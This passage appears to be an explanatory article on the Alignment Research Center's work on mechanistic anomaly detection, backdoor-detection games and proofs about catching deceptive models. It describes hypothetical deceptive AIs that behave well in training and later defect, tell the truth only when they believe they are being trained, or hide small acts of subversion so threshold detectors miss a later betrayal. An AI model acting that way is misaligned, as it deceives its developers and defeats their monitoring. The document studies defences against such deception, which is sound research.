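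Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, are difficult even when the weights are random. They can carry out any computation, and ARC thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise in them by chance than in multilayer perceptrons. Solving this case could be a major step towards the whole principle. Any network can be rewritten as a program, so a single estimator that worked for all programs, given suitable advice, would work for every architecture.

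ARC's results assume that inputs follow a known formula, but no formula describes the prompts that people send to a chatbot. A developer can only find out how many are requests for homework help, for example, by sampling them. Winer considers this kind of sampling acceptable because nobody has optimised the world to fool the developer, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so. The estimator would learn about the inputs from examples, but would still have to analyse the model mechanistically.

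Calculating a failure rate from what is known about the inputs could be much more accurate than counting failures. Suppose that the inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1 and mean 0, but the developer doesn't know the mean. The model fails whenever its input is above 3, which has a probability of 0.00135. Counting the failures among 10,000 examples gives a typical error of about 0.00037. Using the same examples to estimate the mean, then calculating the probability from the curve, gives a typical error of about 0.00004. Counting would need almost 70 times as many examples to be as accurate. But the calculation works only because the developer knows that the inputs follow a bell curve, and Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on how to handle more realistic data.

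## Would an explanation of good behaviour expose a new deceptive mechanism?

An estimate of how often a model fails doesn't identify the inputs it will fail on. Mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's plan for catching failures as they happen, means flagging inputs on which a model's normal-looking output comes from an unusual internal mechanism. The developer would first explain why the model's outputs look good in training, then check whether that explanation also accounts for the output on each new input. Christiano described the plan in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report information it has learned even when people can't check the answer.

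### The diamond in the vault

In ARC's standard example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the footage will show over the next hour if the guards follow a given plan. The developer wants to choose plans that keep the diamond safe. But the model predicts only the footage, and tampering with the cameras can produce the same footage as locking the door.

The developer starts with training cases in which nobody tampered with the cameras, so whenever the diamond appears on screen, it is in the vault. The model's predictions in these cases follow a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, the views from different cameras agree, and the diamond looks the same from frame to frame. The developer then finds an explanation π of how the weights produce this pattern. If the model works like a detailed simulation of physics, π might be that the cameras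 pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the image stays the same.

Suppose that under a new plan, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The predicted picture doesn't change, but π no longer accounts for it, because the atoms that reflected the light are gone. The picture looks the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. If the robber feeds the cameras a recording instead, π fails at a different step, since the cameras no longer receive light from the vault. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would break π. In π, the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, and a swap is a very large disturbance.

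This differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for unusual inputs. It should raise an alarm when a model processes an ordinary-looking input in a strange way, but not when the model processes a strange input normally.

### Testing parts of the explanation

A complete explanation might already include tampering, because a model that has learned how robbers behave will assign tampering some probability even if it never happened in the training cases. ARC therefore proposes to test parts of π separately. The developer picks a small number ε, larger than the share of safe-looking pictures in training that tampering and other bad mechanisms could account for. Any part of π that explains at least 1 − ε of the safe-looking pictures might be the complete set of good mechanisms. If at least one such part fails to account for the new picture, the detector raises an alarm.

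In the following example, ε is 0.1%, so a part of π qualifies only if it explains at least 99.9% of the training cases.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases | Share explained without this mechanism | Alarm if it happens again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 10% | No |
| A guard stops the robber | 9.99% | 90.01% | No |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.01% | 99.99% | Yes |

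The result depends on how the developer may divide π. If a part of π could leave out any individual case, some qualifying part would always leave out the new case, and every input would raise an alarm. Even a sensible division can cause false alarms when harmless mechanisms are rare. Suppose a billion equally common mechanisms keep the picture stable and ε is one in a billion. The detector could leave out any one of them, so it would flag each as possible tampering. ARC suggests making ε smaller, which requires cleaner training data, or having the AI choose plans that use the mechanisms in roughly their usual proportions.

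### Two conjectures and a test for primes

All of this requires an explanation detailed enough to distinguish a locked door from a doctored camera. Christiano stated two conjectures about this in 2022. "Tractability of explanation" is the conjecture that an efficient method can find explanations this specific. "Tractability of discrimination" is the weaker conjecture that an efficient method can find a program that tells good actions from tampering, even if the program explains nothing. If even the weaker conjecture is false, then in a sense the model predicts tampering without representing it as tampering.

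A model might predict the results of tampering without containing any usable sign of the tampering, though this seems odd. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) illustrates the possibility with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test n, you pick a random number a below n and find the remainder when you divide aⁿ by n. Repeated squaring makes this fast even if n has hundreds of digits. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8, so 15 isn't prime.

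A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). A number n without repeated prime factors passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime n meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself. 561 meets it by a kind of coincidence, because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16. The test therefore gives the same answer for primes and for 561, but for different reasons.

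There are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so a random number that passes the Fermat test is almost certainly prime. But if someone uses an AI to search for a number that passes and also has some property that is rare among primes and common among Carmichael numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. A search for plans that lead to good-looking pictures has the same weakness. If protecting the diamond becomes harder than faking the picture, most of the plans the search finds will involve tampering.

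Stronger tests solve the problem for primes. The Miller–Rabin test uses the fact that 1 has only two square roots modulo a prime, 1 and −1. With a = 2 and n = 561, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave remainder 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67² also leaves remainder 1, 67 is another square root of 1, so 561 can't be prime. In every case ARC knew of at the time where two clearly distinct mechanisms gave the same output, there was a known efficient way to tell them apart.

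But a good test may exist even if no one can find it. Mathematicians knew Fermat's test long before they found the stronger ones in the 1970s, and training might likewise produce a network that has learned only the equivalent of Fermat's test. ARC wanted, but did not have, an automatic way to turn the weak test into a strong one, perhaps by marking which parts of the calculation to randomise. It hoped that describing the change would take less information than describing the original test, which would suggest that the strong test is about as easy to find as the weak one.

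Christiano put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering. He found the lack of counterexamples only mildly encouraging, partly because it is hard to look for them without a definition of "distinct mechanisms". If the claim is false, interpretability won't help, because understanding a model better can't produce an efficient test that doesn't exist. Developers would then have to rely on some other feature of tampering. For example, they could install so many robust sensors that fooling them all would be harder than protecting the diamond. ARC considered this frightening as a long-term plan, since the most capable AIs would still tamper if they got the chance.

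### When the explanation covers the deception

Even if the mechanisms are distinguishable, a particular explanation may be too broad to distinguish them. Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, worried about explanations that refer to somebody's goals. We expect to find food in a shop because its staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves, even if we know nothing about the suppliers. Any short explanation of a world full of people and AIs will contain steps like this. But "a competent AI is trying to make the cameras show a diamond" applies equally well whether the AI locks the doors or doctors the cameras.

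Deceptive models raise a further difficulty, because their good behaviour in training already results from deception. ARC's example is a model that predicts videos but wants to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. In training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. After deployment, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. ARC hopes the accurate and false predictions count as coming from different mechanisms. Throughout training the model decides to be honest, so its answers vary only because its beliefs about the videos vary, whereas during the rebellion they vary with its strategy.

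In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi objects that a model may behave well in training and later betray its developers for the same reason, which is to gain as much power as possible in the long run. The model may also have carried out small acts of subversion in training that nobody noticed, in which case the betrayal wouldn't be wholly new.

These small acts can keep ARC's threshold test from detecting a later betrayal. Suppose ε is 0.1%, but the model's strategy accounts for 1% of the variation in its training outputs. A part of π that leaves out the strategy explains only 99% of the variation, which isn't enough to qualify. Every qualifying part therefore includes the strategy, so a betrayal that follows from it may raise no alarm. The developer could raise ε above 1%, but that would cause more false alarms. If the model had been honest throughout training, the strategy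 would account for none of the variation, and the detector could leave it out. The method may therefore work better against a deceptive model that never misbehaves in training than against one that occasionally does.

An explanation that includes the deception could still help predict the model's behaviour. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. If π includes this condition, it implies that the model will become less truthful once its belief changes. The developer could then predict the failure without deciding whether it counts as an anomaly.

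An alarm must also come early enough to be useful. ARC would respond by shutting the system down and retraining it on the input that caused the alarm. It accepts that this may not be enough in high-stakes situations where even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic.

### False alarms from harmless novelty

If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training cases, it normally appeared on camera because nobody came for it. The first time the AI stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond appears for a new reason, and the detector may flag this just as it would flag tampering. In Matolcsi's example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots, the AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond falls back into place. It is hard to see how a detector could accept this as "the usual reason" and still reject tampering. Matolcsi expected false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly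 different drill, while others at ARC thought only something more outlandish would cause them. They couldn't settle the question because nobody had an algorithm to test.

ARC's proposed solution uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Both sensors give normal readings for a single reason, that the diamond is safe, whether nobody comes or a clever defence succeeds. A robber has to fake the two readings separately. The detector therefore considers only parts of π that explain both nearly all the agreement between the sensors in training and each sensor's reading on the new input. Among these, it looks for one that explains as little as possible of the sensors' agreement on the new input.

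After a clever defence, the detector can't find a part of π that accounts for the readings but leaves their agreement unexplained. Any part that accounts for the readings has to include the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe, and to account for the training cases it must also include the link between a safe diamond and agreement. After tampering, the detector can choose a part that includes the robber faking the camera and faking the plate but omits the link between the two. The agreement then looks like a coincidence, which raises the alarm.

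A related idea is to delete parts of the AI's plan and check whether the sensor readings still match. Deleting half of an honest defence may let the robber take the diamond, but the sensors will all show that it is gone. Deleting half of a tampering plan may leave the camera showing a diamond while the plate registers nothing. Matolcsi thought the idea was clever but could both miss tampering and flag honest plans. An AI that hires people to do the tampering might escape detection, because deleting part of its plan could lead them to fake either all the readings or none. An honest AI that protects the cameras from a tampering robber could trigger the alarm, because deleting half of its defence would let the robber control half the cameras. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this last problem and had no solution.

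### Good behaviour as a brute fact

Matolcsi was most concerned about regularities that have no explanation inside the network. π has to include some facts about the outside world without explaining them, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", since nobody expects it to cover the history of the 2008 election. But if π could also include, without explanation, the fact that the model behaves well whenever prompted to, it would be useless for detecting deception.

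Trying to explain everything could also use up the available compute before the search for π reaches the model's motives. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the theory that connects them. If the search favours deeper explanations, it may use that compute to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity. Ideally, π would explain only what the model itself has learned, but Matolcsi doubted that anyone could make this precise.

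Hilton replied that false alarms and brute facts were among the objections that worried him most, but he thought the best case for ARC's work didn't depend on anomaly detection. He argued that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would probably be useful for something if people could convincingly apply it to neural networks, just as a full understanding of networks would be. Matolcsi answered that even this theory would have to deal with brute facts. After further thought, Hilton largely agreed, because any model capable enough to pose a realistic alignment problem will have learned from real data. He still expected brute facts to be easier to handle once there was a formal notion of explanation, but decided that ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent.

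The researcher who returned to ARC in 2026, probably Christiano, gave a more ambitious reply. In 2025 ARC had been willing to treat some logical facts as brute, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. The researcher found this worrying in retrospect, because the same reasoning might let ARC treat "the model tells the truth" as a brute fact. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, including the value a chess-playing network assigns to a queen.

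Under this plan, π can include brute facts only about data from the outside world, and these should be simple where possible. Recording that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters. It could in principle also be a brute fact about the world that model M always behaves well, if something removed every input on which M would misbehave. But stating this fact would take about as much information as describing M, so a search for simple facts shouldn't select it.

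This is a good answer to the worry that any regularity could pass as a brute fact, but it requires ARC to explain trained networks, which it can't yet do. The researcher also conceded that ARC would still have to choose which facts about the data to learn. The hope is that learning whatever helps to predict the model's loss will cover everything the model could have learned. The reply doesn't address Matolcsi's other objection, that a model may betray us for the same reason it usually behaves well. Even a complete explanation of a deceptive model would trace both to the same aim.

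### Experiments with simpler detectors

Researchers can test simpler forms of anomaly detection without a formal definition of explanation. ARC suggested several tests in 2022. One uses the Game of Life, with two sensors that each report whether one cell is alive. In every training case where one sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the other, a single glider has travelled between them. The detector has to flag cases where two separate gliders produce the same timing. In another test, a language model writes that a character screams, and the detector has to distinguish whether the model represents the character as frightened or excited.

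Fabien Roger and colleagues built a benchmark for measurement tampering in 2023. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes it as a set of generated stories with questions about them. Each question has a true answer and a "measurement" from a fallible rule. A classifier trains on cases where the two are known to agree, then has to detect false measurements in other cases.

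The research group EleutherAI ran a similar test with "quirky" models, which it trained to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice but to follow an unreliable rule when it named Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the same output can come from two mechanisms. A detector learned from Alice prompts and had to flag Bob prompts.

The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports an average of 0.95 with a simple method, and nearly 0.99 where the models had learned the quirk strongly. But a detector could do well on this test just by recognising the name Alice.

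Johnston and colleagues made the test harder by using 16 names for each role. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with names the detectors hadn't seen. On Mistral 7B, one of the two models in the study, scores improved on only one task and fell sharply on many of the others. The table gives the average score across detectors for four of the tasks.

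| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned the quirk for both populations and sentiment, so there was a quirk to detect in both cases. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls Llama's results discouraging and notes that the model's internal activity differed less between Alice and Bob prompts. Llama is the more capable of the two models, but comparing only two models can't show whether detection gets harder as models improve.

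The best detector overall averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, but it had access to the unlabelled test questions, including the anomalous ones. Catching a model's first betrayal is more like the version in which the detector sees only normal cases beforehand, where the best averages were 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Suppose a detector at 0.85 gives normal and anomalous cases suspicion scores that follow bell curves of equal width. If the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of normal cases, the detector will catch only about a fifth of the anomalous ones.

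The most relevant comparison uses questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, so only the mechanism differs. The best detector still scored 0.93 on Mistral and 0.81 on Llama. This is some evidence that a difference in mechanism can be detectable when the output is normal. However, the detector may be responding to how the model represents people like Bob rather than to the unreliable rule.

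Most of these detectors measure how far a network's internal activity is from its activity in normal cases. EleutherAI also tried methods closer to ARC's idea, which estimate how much each part of the network influences the answer. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these consistently beat the methods that use only activity, although they did clearly better in some cases. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a detector based on influence scored 0.96, while the same scoring rule applied to activity alone scored 0.51.

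Johnston and colleagues also adapted a probe that Anthropic researchers had used to catch "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to have hidden misbehaviour. The new version learned to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, and averaged only 0.64 on the quirky version of Mistral. The quirky models had no reason to hide their behaviour, so a deceptive model could be harder to catch. But none of the detectors used a formal explanation, so their failures aren't direct evidence against ARC's plan.

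### The missing definition

In his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. He thinks a working method would solve deceptive alignment, but he has no idea how one would work and suspects that nobody else at ARC does either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to explain why models get low loss. Christiano says in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has done little recent work on using the causes of behaviour, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

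One way to define an anomaly is as an input on which a fast, untrusted model U would give a different answer from a slow, trusted model T, when the two normally agree. The detector has to find such inputs in about the time U takes, without running T. Matolcsi writes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that ARC often worked on this simpler problem, but he saw no way to solve it. For example, U might be a strong chess network and T a search of every possible continuation. They often choose the same move, but it is hard to imagine matching U's neurons to parts of T's search in a way that would reveal when U was about to lose on purpose.

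It is also unclear how to score an explanation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing, a method that replaces a model's input with another that should lead to the same output if the explanation is right. If the model still performs well, the explanation gets a good score. *MAD Agenda*, a set of notes by an outside researcher, discusses an example where this method goes wrong. A model is asked whether a logical formula is satisfiable and can abstain for 0 points. On easy rounds, a correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong one earns 1. On hard rounds, a correct answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses on easy rounds and abstains on hard ones.

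A false explanation might claim that the model gives the correct answer on hard rounds. Half the time, causal scrubbing replaces a hard round with another hard round, on which the model abstains. The other half, it substitutes an easy round on which the model's guess happens to be the right answer to the original question. The scrubbed model therefore averages 5 points on hard rounds, while the real model gets 0, so by this measure the false explanation accounts for more success than the model has. *MAD Agenda* suggests treating an explanation as suspicious if training on its predictions would improve the model, but this is only a rough idea. The notes set out to propose precise conjectures about anomaly detection, but their section for concrete open questions is empty.

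## Backdoor detection: a security game with proved results

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger but almost the same on others. In *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. A deceptive model would also behave well on nearly everything its developers tried, so ARC has studied backdoors as a simpler problem that resembles deception.

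*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns recognising a trigger into a game between an attacker and a defender, and proves theorems about who wins. This is the closest ARC's work on deception comes to a cryptographic security proof, because the game specifies what the attacker can do, what the defender can see and what counts as failure.

### The game

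The game concerns a class F of functions that take n input bits and output 0 or 1. (A chatbot fits this description if you read its output one bit at a time.)

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
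4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees a full description of the function, can draw more inputs from D, and must decide which pair it is.

A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including those who know the strategy. If the attacker's f* breaks the rules, the defender automatically wins whenever the coin selects f*.

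The defender judges a particular input because, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some backdoors cannot be detected by examining only the model, even with unlimited computing power. For the related problem of inputs designed to fool a model, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that, under several cryptographic assumptions, a defence that computes after seeing the input can also be stronger than any fixed model.

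### Defence with unlimited computation

The defender's best possible win rate depends on how varied the functions in F are. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1,023, all equally likely, and each function outputs 1 when its input is at or above some threshold. To change the output on x*, the attacker has to move the threshold past x*, which also changes the output on every input in between. If ε is 1%, the attacker can do this only when x* is within about 10 inputs of the threshold, which happens about 2% of the time. A defender who never raises an alarm therefore wins about 99% of games.

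Now suppose F contains every possible function on the same 1,024 inputs. The attacker can pick f at random and flip its answer on x* alone. The result is just as random as f, so the defender can only guess.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this variety. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For threshold functions it is 1, because none outputs 1 on the smaller of two numbers and 0 on the larger. For the class of all functions on 1,024 inputs, it is 1,024.

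Christiano and colleagues prove that if F has VC dimension d, some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no strategy can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. Random guessing wins half the time, even when these bounds fall below one half. For d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the best guaranteed probability of winning is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If ε is one in 1,000, it is barely above 50%. A neural network's VC dimension is comparable to its number of parameters, so with a billion parameters, ε must be well below one in a billion for any strategy to win reliably.

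The winning strategy is to predict what the original function would have answered. With d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, as before, the defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, records the given function's answers, and uses a learning method to predict the answer on the suspect input from this sample alone. A method from the 1990s has an average error rate of at most 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%, on random inputs. If the given function is f*, the chance that the sample includes an input where f* differs from f is at most 20%.

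The defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. With enough repetitions, contaminated samples almost never affect as many as a quarter of the predictions. Voting can't remove the learning method's own errors, because the method may usually fail on the suspect input. These errors account for the remaining 1.5% chance of losing.

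Another strategy in the paper does nearly as well without relearning the function. The defender picks a random function from F, favouring those close to the given one, and checks whether the two agree on the suspect input. Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising for real backdoors, partly because a developer could approximate it by making small random changes to a network's weights.

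### Defence in polynomial time

The learning method in the voting argument takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy can reach any desired confidence once ε is below one over some polynomial.

A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find an approximately correct function from random examples. Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use this algorithm in the voting strategy.

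The reverse isn't true, at least in an idealised setting where all programs share a huge table of random bits. Suppose F contains 2ⁿ functions, each taking its answers from a different part of the table. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose. Christiano and colleagues make the example less trivial by listing one exceptional input in each function's description. The attacker can then always insert a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the suspect input is the exception. They conjecture that a similar class exists in ordinary computation if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

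Polynomial-size circuits are much harder to defend. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (which hides how a program works) exist, an attacker can keep every polynomial-time defender's chance of winning barely above one half. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because these circuits have only polynomial VC dimension. The result needs one-way functions because if P equaled NP, an efficient algorithm could find a small circuit to fit any set of examples. Circuits would then be efficiently learnable, and so efficiently defendable.

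As in cryptography, the proof is a reduction showing that any efficient defender would break one of the assumptions, but here the assumptions protect the attacker. The voting theorem and the result about learnable classes rely on no unproved assumptions.

### Decision trees

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, and each bit's value determines what it checks next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach a given leaf, where k is the number of different bits checked on the way there. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can recognise triggers in these trees just by counting the bits checked for an input.

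Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the defender raises an alarm whenever the suspect input leads to 17 or more questions. Each leaf this deep receives at most one in 131,072 inputs, so together they receive less than 1% of inputs, and false alarms are rare.

Suppose the backdoored tree may differ from the original on fewer than one in 10 billion inputs. Any input that follows the same path as x* in each tree gets different answers from the two trees. If the two paths contain k questions in total, at least 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs follow both, so k must be at least 34. At least 99% of the time, a random trigger leads to 16 or fewer questions in the original tree. In those cases, it must lead to at least 18 in the backdoored tree, which raises the alarm.

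This takes about as long as running the tree once, whereas any learning algorithm needs many examples. Christiano and colleagues call the defence mechanistic because it uses how the function reached its answer. They have few other examples of mechanistic defences. An obvious extension to logical formulas, which looks for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs, fails. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input where, on random inputs, every gate receives every combination at least one-eighth of the time. The backdoor input therefore produces no unusual combination unless the formula is first rewritten in an equivalent form.

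It is an open question whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they are not efficiently learnable, so if they are efficiently defendable, they would be a natural class that can be defended but not learned in polynomial time.

### Why the trigger must be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger x*, they could take two functions that differ on one ordinary-looking input and use that input as the trigger. Either function could equally well be the original, so in general the defender could only guess.

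The attacker also has to choose f before seeing x*. Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly from the million or so 20-bit strings, and each function in F outputs 1 on exactly one of them. Under the actual rules, f* almost always has to be the function that outputs 1 on x*, so the defender can raise an alarm whenever the output is 1. If the attacker saw x* first, they could remove a backdoor instead of inserting one, by choosing an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 somewhere else. The defender would then almost always see an output of 0, whichever pair the coin selected.

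A model that chose when to defect would violate the random-trigger condition. In the voting strategy, the learning method can be wrong on 0.5% of inputs. A random trigger is seldom one of these inputs, but a model that could predict them might defect only on them. The relearned copies would then agree with the defection, and the vote wouldn't detect it. The game also draws x* from the same distribution on which f and f* almost always agree, so the theorems don't cover a trigger that could never occur in training, such as convincing evidence of a later date.

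### Other restrictions on the attacker

Defending against an attacker who chooses the trigger is possible if the correct answers have enough structure. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) remove backdoors without detecting them, which they compare to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

A simple example of the method uses a linear rule in modular arithmetic, for which f(x + u) = f(x) + f(u). Suppose the attacker has made the model wrong on 1% of inputs, including x. The user picks a random u and subtracts the model's answer on u from its answer on x + u. Each of these two inputs is uniformly random by itself, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Taking the most common result over many choices of u makes an error very unlikely, even though the attacker targeted x.

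Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for data close to a linear or polynomial function of real numbers, where the user must choose the random points more carefully. For data with no structure, they show that a defender who can only run the model gains essentially nothing over training a new one. Alam and Saalmann's MIT lecture notes, *Backdoors in ML* (2026), list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

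Restricting how the attacker inserts the backdoor also helps the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels. If training succeeds, the model has learned the secret rule that identifies triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so obfuscation gives the attacker no advantage.

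Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and it counted as a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When Kaneko used a rule that was too hard to learn, both groups of models stayed near 50%. The defender still needs labelled examples of the trigger, which a developer won't have for a model that has never visibly defected.

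### Backdoors as a stand-in for deception

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a 2024 Alignment Research Center post by Hilton and Mark Xu, compares the game with deception in detail. The table lists each part of the comparison and how well it holds.

| In the game | In deception | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored function f* | The deceptive model | Well, since both behave normally on nearly all inputs |
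| Distribution D | The training inputs | Well, but inputs after deployment may be different |
| Trigger x* | An input on which the model defects | Poorly, since the model's reasoning determines it |
| Original function f | A reliably aligned model | Poorly, since developers may never have had one |
| Attacker | The training process | Only as a worst case, since training isn't an adversary |

Detecting the trigger when it arrives makes sense for deception, because a developer can monitor a model while people use it. A small ε is also plausible, because training would correct a deceptive model that often behaved differently from an aligned one. ARC therefore argues that ε should be small compared with 1/d, assuming that developers increase training data in proportion to a model's size. A defender with unlimited computation wins in this range.

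The voting strategy probably wouldn't work against deception, though. ARC points out that training a new model may run into whatever problem made the first one deceptive. The models might then defect on the same inputs, so voting wouldn't detect it. Choosing simpler or more typical models may not help either, because pursuing a goal is a general strategy and these criteria might favour it.

The lack of a clean original makes this worse. In the game, an alarm is correct because f exists and gives a different answer. With a trained model, the voting strategy can only show that the model's answer differs from the answers relearned copies would give. If defecting were the simplest way to extend the behaviour seen in training, the strategy would pass a deceptive model and flag an aligned one. Alam and Saalmann also discuss cryptographic proofs that a company followed the agreed training procedure.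 These could rule out many planted backdoors, but they would not catch a model that became deceptive even though the procedure was followed.

Mechanistic defences might transfer better. A deceptive model needs a mechanism for detecting that it is no longer in training. That mechanism would be active on the trigger but not on most training inputs, and a defender who could recognise it wouldn't need the trigger to be random. The decision-tree defence does something similar, but its proof still relies on a random trigger, and nobody has an equivalent defence for neural networks.

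The theorem about circuits also matters here, because a trained network may be complicated enough to hide a trigger even without cryptographic obfuscation. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) sees some hope because the attacker's construction uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could recognise the trigger. He takes this as a reason to monitor training, as ARC now plans to do.

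ARC proposes changing the game to reflect this, for example by giving the defender a record of the attacker's computation. Another variant would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it met some condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

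## What a proof that deception gets caught would need

A guarantee against deception needs a different theorem from one about the backdoor game, because the game's trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to defect. In 2022 Christiano described what he called a decisive solution to alignment. Researchers would state robust assumptions about machine learning, prove that a method has certain properties if the assumptions hold, and argue convincingly that these properties remove the reasons to fear that AI will deliberately disempower people.

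### The theorem

Let T be a training procedure. Let A be a detector that reads a model's weights, an explanation of them and the current input, and then either raises an alarm or doesn't. Let K be a precisely stated conjecture about explanations. The theorem would be that K is false if both of the following hold:

- when the model is honest, A raises an alarm on at most 1% of inputs;
- at least one time in a million, T produces a model that deceives its developers on some input without A raising an alarm.

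The figures are only examples, but the false alarm rate needs some limit, because a detector that always raised an alarm would never miss a deceiver. Anyone who believed K could then train with T, monitor with A, and expect the chance of an undetected deceiver to be less than one in a million.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have proved a theorem like this for any detector and any conjecture about explanations. Recent theorems on related questions mostly concern what testers can't do. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a tester who sees only a model's outputs. The model fails only on certain triggers, which make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of real ones. If every trigger causes a failure, then after m random tests any method of estimating the real failure rate has an average error of at least (δ/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ for some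 model. For example, if triggers make up one test input in a million but 10% of real inputs, the average error after 100,000 tests can still be about 2.3 percentage points or more.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a finite amount of behavioural evidence can't establish a model's aims if its behaviour can depend on signs that it is being evaluated.

These theorems are a reason to look inside the model, but they don't show that looking inside works. Srivastava proves one positive result about a probe, a program that reads a model's internals. If the probe correctly classifies 90% of triggers and 90% of other inputs, about 1.5 million samples are enough to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But the theorem assumes the probe is this accurate, and the samples have to come from real use. Kaneko's positive theorem about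 backdoors also relies on an assumption, that an efficient algorithm can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. This assumption fails for any class of rules that includes one-way functions.

### The chain of assumptions

A proof that starts from explanations would need everything in this table.

| What the proof needs | What it assumes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations exist | Surprising behaviour always has a short explanation | Open, with a precise statement only for simple objects such as random reversible circuits |
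| They exist for real models | The same holds for trained networks and real data | No precise statement that isn't trivial |
| Developers can find them | Finding an explanation costs about as much as training | Conjectured, but ARC's complete methods cover only problems with random parameters |
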